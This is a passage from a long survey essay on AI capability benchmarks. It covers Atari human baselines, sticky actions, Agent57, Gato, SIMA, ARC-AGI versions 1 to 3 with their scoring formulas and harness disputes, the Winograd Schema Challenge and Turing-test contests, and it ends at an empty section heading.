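DeepMind described the person who set its human baseline as a professional games tester, while Toromanoff and colleagues call the same baseline a beginner's. Both descriptions are understandable, because the tester played games for a living but had practised each of these games for only about two hours.

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed comparing agents with world records instead of the tester, and found records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400%. Their agent, an improved version of a DQN descendant, Rainbow, was among the strongest of its time, but its median score was only 3.1% of the way from random play to the record. It beat the record in four games.

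They also objected to time limits. Researchers often stopped each game after five or thirty minutes, whereas people had set records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, an agent may never die, so its score mostly reflects how long it was allowed to play. They suggested stopping a game only when the agent had gone five minutes without a reward.

Agent57 came a year later and was much stronger. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports its scores after 90 billion frames of training, from a later set of runs than those in the original Agent57 paper. Dividing these scores by each baseline gives the following results for five of the games.

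| Game | Agent57's score | Relative to the tester | Relative to the world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 252,890 | 3,654% | 100% |
| Assault | 49,198 | 10,668% | 585% |
| Asterix | 763,477 | 9,268% | 76% |
| Q*bert | 437,607 | 3,297% | 18% |
| Asteroids | 105,058 | 224% | 1% |

The comparison is rough because the records date from July 2019 and the playing times differ. Still, it shows that neither "superhuman" nor "far below the best humans" describes Agent57's play in every game.

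A record is also an odd definition of human level, because almost nobody could reach the record at one of these games, let alone at all 58. A person who played every game as well as the tester would seem a good all-round player. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the baseline might underestimate people and defended it as a standard of "reasonable performance". It is a sensible pass mark for broad competence, but a program that exceeds it should not be called superhuman, because that word suggests a comparison with the best players.

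### Memorised moves and decades of practice

The original Atari games have almost no randomness. The same button presses from the start always lead to the same result, so a program can do well by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. To demonstrate the problem, Bellemare and others built a program called the Brute, which records everything it has tried, replays the best sequence and occasionally makes a random change. In one evaluation it beat the best learning method of the time at 45 of 55 games.

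In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used sticky actions to stop agents from succeeding with memorised sequences of moves. At each frame, there is a 25% chance that the console repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A player who watches the screen can correct for the delay, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. They compared average scores with and without sticky actions.

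| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN had therefore learned to respond to the screen, at least in these games, and the objection did not overturn its result. But nobody could have seen this difference between DQN and the Brute from the old scores alone at Asterix or Space Invaders, where the Brute scored higher.

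Machado and colleagues also found that researchers had stopped following the original division into games for tuning and games for testing. Some chose settings using all the games, and others used different settings for each game. Machado and colleagues recommended restoring the division and not telling the agent when it had lost a life, which is game-specific information. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the stricter rules, its median score relative to the records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop was nearly as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow when both followed the same rules.

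The gap in practice time is harder to excuse. Agents commonly trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play at normal speed, while the human tester had about two hours. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to beat the tester at Skiing.

The Atari 100k benchmark, introduced in 2019, allows an agent only 100,000 steps in each game. An agent usually holds each action for four frames, so this is just under two hours of play. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, became the first program to exceed the tester's level on the median game under this limit. However, the benchmark has only 26 games, and its designers chose ones that existing methods could learn, so the result does not show that a program could learn all 57 so quickly.

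Other researchers kept all 57 games and reduced the practice needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes MEME, an agent that beat the tester at every game with about 390 million frames, or two and a half months of play. At Alien, MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored 3,094 after a billion. This answers much of the complaint about efficiency, but the kind of generality is the same, because MEME also starts with a new network for each game.

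### Gato and the claim that only scale remained

DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted words, pictures, button presses and joint movements into the same kind of sequence and trained the network to predict what came next. Gato learned the games and robot tasks mostly by imitating recordings of other programs that had already been trained on them.

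Gato was trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of them. It matched or beat the usual human baseline at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44. At this size, therefore, learning all the tasks together made the network worse at Atari.

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's authors, wrote on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that what remained was a matter of scale, though his list of remaining work also included better memory, faster models and new kinds of data. The argument for this view was that a network with more capacity would have less need to sacrifice performance on one task to improve on another, and that language models had improved steadily as they grew.

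Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Gato had gathered many skills without showing the understanding that would let it acquire new ones. The most relevant evidence came from the Gato paper, which tested the network on tasks left out of its training. On some of these tasks, earlier training helped it learn from a few demonstrations, but on the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training learned better. If training on dozens of Atari games does not help a network learn one more, the network resembles a collection of separate players stored together.

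De Freitas was right that larger models would become far more general. But they did so mainly by learning from huge amounts of text and later by practising reasoning. Gato's result did not show that imitating more game recordings would have been enough.

### Games the agent has not trained on

SIMA, which DeepMind introduced in March 2024, follows spoken or written instructions in three-dimensional commercial games. It takes the screen image as input and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, adds Google's large language model Gemini so that the agent can reason about a goal and explain its plan. The original SIMA completed 31% of test tasks, compared with 71% for people, and SIMA 2 completed about twice as many as the original.

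DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in games outside its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA, and in worlds generated by another AI model. SIMA 2 did better there than its predecessor. Unlike the Atari results, this is direct evidence of skill carrying over to unseen games. The tasks were mostly short instructions, such as finding an object or gathering a material, which are much easier than finishing the game. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 still had a short memory and struggled with long tasks and precise control.

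General language models have also played commercial games. In February 2025 Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red, and it won three of the eight badges that mark a player's progress. In May Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue. Its first full run took about 800 hours and its second about 400. Neither company had built its model to play Pokémon, so the results are impressive as examples of one model doing many things.

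The Pokémon results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar games. The internet has many Pokémon guides, and Gemini's harness, built by an independent engineer, read information from the game's memory and supplied a map of the places already visited. The benchmark VideoGameBench (2025) removed most of that help and gave models only the screen and basic instructions for games from the 1990s. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. The harness, the choice of games and the need to react in real time each explain part of the gap between the two results.

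### AI GameStore and the space of human games

Ying and colleagues, who weight games by human interest, want to test agents on a sample of all the games people might invent and enjoy. They argue that people design games to practise the skills they need in life, so all these games together should cover most of human intelligence. Their argument is plausible for planning, memory and spatial skill, but less convincing for abilities that games seldom exercise, such as caring for a sick relative or realising over several years that a career was a mistake.

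AI GameStore is the researchers' first step. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of 100 games from the App Store and Steam. Automatic tests checked each version for faults, and then a person played it and asked for changes, usually in four or five rounds. A new game took about 30 minutes to produce. The researchers keep 90% of the games private and can add more, so training for the test would be difficult. But a model may already know the commercial originals, and human raters found that the copies had very similar rules.

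Seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta each played every game three times, for two minutes of game time. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. The models took more than twelve times as long as the human players, including pauses for computation.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean of scores that varied widely between games. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and reached between 10 and 30% of the human level on most of the others. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 27 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.5 but an ordinary average of 18. If Ying and colleagues had set the lower limit for scores at 0.1 instead of 1, the same model's geometric mean could have fallen to 3.8.

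The models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions do not explain the gap. They had the most trouble with games where a player must remember earlier events, plan ahead or discover how the game works. They did best at games that required only one ability.

These models date from 2025, and the three leading companies have released several newer ones since, so 8.5% may no longer reflect the current level. The closest later evidence is a 2026 test by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played Earthborne Rangers, a card game that can take people dozens of attempts to master. The models received the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of their attempts counted, so they could experiment early on without lowering their scores.

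An expert human scored 20 out of 21. All three models scored far lower and did not improve over 30 attempts. We cannot infer from Epoch AI's result how these models would do on AI GameStore, because an expert is a much harder standard than AI GameStore's median player and a card game does not test the same skills as an arcade game. The result does suggest that models newer than those in Ying and colleagues' study were still weak at learning from repeated play.

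### What each milestone established

| Milestone | One algorithm, retrained for each game | One network for many games | Games never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | Partly: above 75% of the tester's score at 29 of 49 games | No | No |
| MuZero, 2019 | Mostly: above the tester at 51 of 57 | No | No |
| Agent57, 2020 | Yes: above the tester at all 57 | No | No |
| Gato, 2022 | Not its aim | Yes, often well below expert level | Little evidence |
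| SIMA 2, 2025 | Not its aim | Yes, for following instructions | Partly, on short tasks |
| Models on AI GameStore, 2026 | Not its aim | Yes, at a low level | Far below the median human |

Agent57 is the clearest case of a system passing a test as worded. The objections changed how people interpreted the result, mainly because the test didn't specify how much practice was allowed or whether the same network had to play every game. Later tests define their conditions more fully. AI GameStore fixes the playing time and the human comparison, and ARC-AGI-3 gives its players small games without instructions. A developer could now state in advance that one model must match the median person at unseen games after two minutes of play. A system that met that condition would show much more than Agent57 did.

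## Learning unfamiliar puzzles: three generations of ARC-AGI

An Atari score doesn't show how much practice an agent needed, which for Agent57 at Skiing was about 41 years of play. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made practice central in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a person who learns a game in two hours shows far more intelligence than a program that needs decades to reach the same score.

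Chollet distrusted skill at any fixed task because developers can buy it. They can build knowledge of the task into a program, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or give the program unlimited practice. His measure therefore compares the skill a system reaches with what the system needed to get there. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

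Priors are the knowledge a system has from the start, and experience is the practice it gets. The difficulty of generalising is high when a task is unlike anything the system has practised. The full version expresses all three as quantities of information that, like Legg and Hutter's K, no program can compute in general.

A practical test can still limit the role of priors and experience by using puzzles that nobody can prepare for. With his paper, Chollet published a set of such puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded to run the tests, explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and its handful of examples is too little data for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles require only what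 psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that an object holds together when it moves.

### A small puzzle worked through

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the input into the output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is a very easy example, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells.

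```
          Example 1      Example 2      Test

Input     B B . . .      B B . . .      . Y Y . .
          B . . . .      . . . R R      . . . . G
          . . . . R      . . . R R      . . . G G

Output    B B . . .      . . . . .
          B . . . .      . . . R R          ?
          . . . . .      . . . R R
```

In the first example the blue shape stays and the red cell disappears. The rule could be to delete red, to keep whatever is in the top left corner, or to keep the largest shape. In the second example a red shape on the right stays and the blue shape in the corner disappears, so only "keep the largest shape" still fits. The largest shape in the test is green, so the answer is the grid without the two yellow cells.

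Most people see this at once because they see shapes rather than fifteen separate cells. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver has to get every cell of the output right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the rules of the 2026 contest, allows two attempts at each test grid.

### Years of low scores and the o3 result

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. Most entrants used this approach for the next three years. Language models grew much larger over the same period but hardly improved at the puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that scores went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

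In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes and a pass mark of 85% for the Grand Prize. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest, still below the pass mark. The main advance was test-time training, in which a program adjusts its neural network using a puzzle's examples before answering.

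That December OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% within the $10,000 computing limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which is separate from the contest. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. Even if the smaller run had cost only $2,000, the larger one would have cost about $344,000 at the same rates. Chollet, who had long argued that larger language models would not solve these puzzles, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

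Whether o3 had reached 85% therefore depended on whether cost counted, because only the version that far exceeded the budget scored above that mark. Neither that version nor the one within the budget could have won the prize, because contest entries have to run without internet access and winners must publish their code. ARC Prize named o3 in its 2025 rules as an example of a system that cannot enter.

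### ARC-AGI-2 and the second route to a high score

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles still used grids, but they combined several rules or made the meaning of a symbol depend on its surroundings. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles to confirm that humans could solve them. A puzzle took them about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for one from the original set.

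The contest kept its 85% pass mark for the new puzzles. The best entry in 2025 scored 24.03%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial systems outside the contest scored higher. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 a puzzle, and a system from Poetiq at 54%, for $30 a puzzle. Poetiq's system ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, software checks it against the example pairs, and the model uses the errors to revise it. By March 2026 the AI news site The Decoder considered both versions of the test effectively saturated (*ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*).

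Some of this progress may have come from practice. Because a program can check solutions automatically, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes something like this happened with both versions, by accident or design. Its main example is Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These match the ARC colour code, although the test prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours.

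The example shows that the model had learned the format, which is unsurprising for a famous public benchmark, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq found that many models did significantly worse on unpublished puzzles than on public ones, so familiarity probably explains part of their public scores. Under Chollet's definition, training on a million similar puzzles adds to a system's experience, so the same score then indicates less intelligence. An ARC score measures only skill, and outsiders rarely know how much practice a company's model has had.

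Contestants first met the pass mark in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams exceeded 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the results published on 4 December, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Their programs ran offline on limited hardware, and the teams published their code, so they met the conditions that had excluded o3. Nobody met the pass mark on ARC-AGI-1 within the contest, which moved to harder puzzles after one year.

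By then, the Grand Prize was no longer awarded for reaching 85%. Nobody won it under that rule in 2024 or 2025. For 2026, the organisers guaranteed a Grand Prize of $275,000 to the best written-up solution, judged on six criteria, and offered a separate $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%. Press reports, including Faisal's, say that Chen's score unlocked the Grand Prize, but they describe the earlier rule.

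### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the static grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to find out by acting, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

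The foundation set up its own studio to make the games and tried to keep familiar knowledge out of them. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To check that two games were different, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

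The 25 public games serve only as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation uses them to test models on companies' servers and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are used only for the contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than in earlier versions.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on the first attempt. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

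ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarises the testing as "Humans score 100%". This is true of humans as a group because of how the foundation chose the games. A game counts as fully solvable even if eight of the ten people failed at it, and a typical person who played all the games would probably score well below 100%.

### Scoring by the number of actions

In a trial contest in 2025, the two best programs tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance. The foundation wanted to give little credit for this approach, so the score depends on how many actions a player needs. Only moves sent to the game count as actions, so time spent thinking doesn't affect the score.

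For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, for example the third of five. If h is that person's number of actions and a is the AI's, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The paper also gives the maximum for a level as 115%, although squaring 1.15 gives 132%.)

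Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level l has weight l, and the score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Here k is the number of levels completed. The first fraction caps the score, so an AI that finishes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is. The final result is the average over all games.

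Suppose that a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions.

| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4, which divided by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 27%. Counting only completed levels would give the same AI 80%. A low ARC-AGI-3 score can therefore mean that a system solves most levels slowly, or that it solves hardly any.

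This scoring comes closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles, because it measures how much experience of a new game the player needs. It still doesn't account for practice on similar games during training. The human baseline comes only from people who finished the level, so on hard levels the AI is compared with the better players.

### The dispute over the harness

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Newer models were still below 1% when the foundation published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

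The foundation gave the models very little help. In a short prompt, it told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The model could leave notes for itself in its replies, but any private reasoning was discarded after each move. The foundation argued that people come to its testing centre without tools or coaching, and that a general system should not need a harness made for the task.

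The foundation supported this policy with an experiment. Researchers at Duke University, who had access to only three public games, built a harness, and the foundation then tested it on the rest. With the harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success with specially built harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. The result supports only part of that conclusion, because the researchers had not seen the game on which the model reached 97.1% either.

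Other developers soon built harnesses that had the model write a program simulating the game, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported about 99% with Claude models, and by the end of July one entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had reached 100%. These results are for the public games, which developers can study in advance. The foundation scored 95.3% on these games with a harness that contained as much human knowledge as it could put in.

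OpenAI raised a harder objection on 29 July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large improvement from turning on two ordinary settings of OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers' software uses the model. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model doesn't lose it. Memory matters a great deal in these games because every screen contains 4,096 cells.

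The new score was 38.3%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two figures probably come from different games, 38.3% from the public set and 30.2% from the semi-private one. The new score is about triple the earlier 13.3% on the public set, which matches the word "tripled", but almost five times the 7.8% on the semi-private set. Opus 5's 30.2% is about four times the semi-private record at the time.

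Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He said harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this makes comparisons between companies less equal.

### Astra's results and a pass mark of 85%

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness adds the two settings OpenAI had asked for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning.

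| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

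ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires 100% for this version's Grand Prize, but suppose the old pass mark of 85% applied. Astra would fail at all six reasoning settings with the standard harness and pass at all six with the provider's. The model and the games are the same, so the harness alone would determine the result. If the pass mark were 50%, the reasoning setting would matter too, because with the standard harness Astra would pass only at the top three settings. A requirement that "the model must score 85% on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the harness and the reasoning setting.

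Differences among the scores with the provider's harness mean little, because completely failing one of the 55 games lowers the total by 1.8 percentage points, more than the gap between 98.6% and 99.9%. The 96.7% score with reasoning switched off is more surprising. It suggests that Astra struggled with the standard harness mainly because it could not keep its earlier work, and that it did not need to think for long once it could. That would also explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. A model that does not reason privately may put its working into the visible reply, which it can keep.

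The foundation now publishes both sets of scores. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and the foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The provider's harness is better for measuring what Astra can do, because customers can use the same settings and nobody designed them for these games. The human players also kept their memories between moves.

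With the provider's harness at the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected that AI would still need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. It reports that brute-force programs still do, but that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

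Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For the maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols.

The comparison with people has limits. The baseline is a median member of the public, not an expert, and the score ignores thinking time and money. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. A system that learns from fewer moves but costs 27 times as much is more efficient by ARC-AGI-3's measure but less efficient financially, which employers would care about. The price may fall quickly, as it did for earlier ARC puzzles.

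Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider's harness and 70.3% with the standard one, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the standard harness, at 81.2%. With a pass mark of 85%, all three would fail with that harness. In the offline contest, the best program scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

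### A milestone that the organisers do not call general intelligence

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but not AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events, so they are much simpler than the real world. The organisers write that they made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Their launch paper defined beating the benchmark as matching human action efficiency on games the system sees for the first time, averaged over all the private games. Astra did this on the semi-private games but has not played the 55 contest games, which are closed to models that run on a company's servers.

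A sceptic can object that the organisers will never have to concede that AI has reached AGI, because each time a system passes, they call the test only a step and start on another. The launch paper calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". If no result could ever count as AGI, the claim that AI has not reached it is unfalsifiable, and a low score on the next version shows only that someone has found another hard test.

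The objection is too strong for the individual tests. Each version came with fixed puzzles and a scoring rule, and the organisers' prediction about action efficiency was specific enough for Astra's results to count against it. Chollet has also said what would change his mind. When o3's result appeared, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That condition can be met, and it gives a good reason to replace a test that AI has passed, since the new version continues the search for such tasks. But the condition has no deadline, so designers who fail to find a task this year can keep looking.

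The plans for a fourth version may make the condition harder to apply. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and that it will test invention, with tasks that require new ideas. For ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept only tasks that members of the public had solved without training. If most people cannot do the new tasks, an AI's failure on them will not show a gap between ordinary people and AI. The foundation could avoid much of the argument by testing the tasks on the public again and stating before the launch which score, with which harness, it would accept as closing the gap.

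## Whether passing a test shows the ability it stood for

The ARC Prize Foundation warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. People who set or cite earlier tests often hoped for more. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a general system could pass test T.
2. System S passed test T under the intended conditions.
3. Therefore S is general.

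The argument is valid, so anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject a premise. They can reject premise 1 by claiming that a narrow system could also pass, or premise 2 by claiming that this pass was flawed, for example because the system had already seen the answers. Either objection, if correct, removes a reason to believe that the system is general, but doesn't show that it is narrow.

Few people would defend premise 1 as an absolute rule. A more realistic version is that a narrow system would be very unlikely to pass. Bayes' rule then gives the amount by which a pass should change someone's mind:

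$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{narrow}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{general})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{narrow})}$$

Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of being general and thinks a general system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a narrow system would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the system is general to 91%, but if a narrow system would pass half the time, a pass raises it only to 17%. The value of a test therefore depends heavily on how easily a narrow system could pass it, which is hard to estimate before people have seriously tried to build one that does.

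### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. Each schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to, and the program has to say what the pronoun means. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase.

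The program sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A crude rule such as "choose the most recent noun" works for one sentence and fails for the other, so it scores about 50%, while people should score close to 100%.

The designers also tried to exclude sentences with easy clues. They rejected a pair in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. They also rejected a sentence in which a racing car passed a bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in text. The remaining questions seemed to require common sense about things such as the sizes of objects, how sacks are stacked and ingratitude between friends.

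At the 2016 contest no program did much better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018. Scores rose to 72.5% in May 2019, and that November a version of the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1% after extra training on similar problems.

Several people who built the challenge reviewed its history with the developer of the 72.5% system in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). They accept the scores but conclude that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence, so they accept premise 2 and reject premise 1.

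Their account also helps to explain why premise 1 had seemed safe. The designers had ruled out questions that "simple" word frequencies could answer, without defining "simple" or specifying which texts to count words in. A language model trained on a vast amount of text can use patterns far subtler than "racing car" appearing next to "fast". The designers had also assumed that a program able to use the knowledge behind these questions would know much more and could keep learning. That is reasonable to assume about people, since a child who understands why the trophy doesn't fit can probably also pack a suitcase, but nobody had established that a program's abilities go together in the same way.

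*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) separates two steps in inferring an ability from a test score. The first goes from the score to the thing measured, and the second from the thing measured to the ability people care about. A sprint time is an excellent measure of running speed, but running speed is only loosely related to skill at football. For the schemas, the first step was fairly secure, since RoBERTa could resolve most of these pronouns. The inference failed at the second step, from resolving pronouns to having common sense, which is a matter of construct validity.

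Lewis adds that a test score only loosely connected to an ability can still be used to rank systems. If one system scores 90% and another 57%, the first is probably better at common-sense reasoning too. But a ranking doesn't show that a system has reached a certain level of ability, as a milestone requires.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but the same thing happens with tests of AI. People who want to pass a test look for the easiest way to do so, which may not require the ability the test was meant to detect. In the formula above, their work raises the chance that a narrow system will pass.

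The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the Winograd challenge without any understanding. He wrote this in a February 2011 email to Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's designers. Ed Hovy, another researcher, said the same year that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, who developed the 72.5% system, was a graduate student at the time.

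Goodhart's law explains only part of the failure. It describes a good measure that becomes worse once people optimize for it, but the schemas may never have been a good measure of common sense. The low scores of 2016 couldn't show which was the case, because a test that no program can pass doesn't reveal which kinds of program will eventually pass it. Keeping the questions secret would have helped against programs tuned to particular sentences, but would have done little against a language model that had learned the general pattern.

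### What Turing proposed and the contests that followed

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both claim to be the person, and the interrogator has to decide which one is. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, so he expected the game to test a wide range of abilities.

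Turing predicted in his paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and people have often treated this as a pass mark. He didn't say who the interrogators should be or how much they should know about machines. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, because it had convinced a third of the judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Kocijan and colleagues call the chatbot "clearly non-intelligent".

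The longest series of Turing tests was the Loebner Prize, which the businessman Hugh Loebner founded in 1990. Each year a bronze medal went to the program that the judges found most humanlike, however unconvincing it was. The first program that judges could not tell from a person in text would have won a silver medal, and gold required sound and images as well. No program had won either by the last contest in 2019, three years after Loebner's death. The General Game Playing competition also had an annual winner, but no pass mark. The Loebner Prize had one, but the contest ended just before the arrival of language models that might have reached it.

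### The 2025 result and the persona prompt

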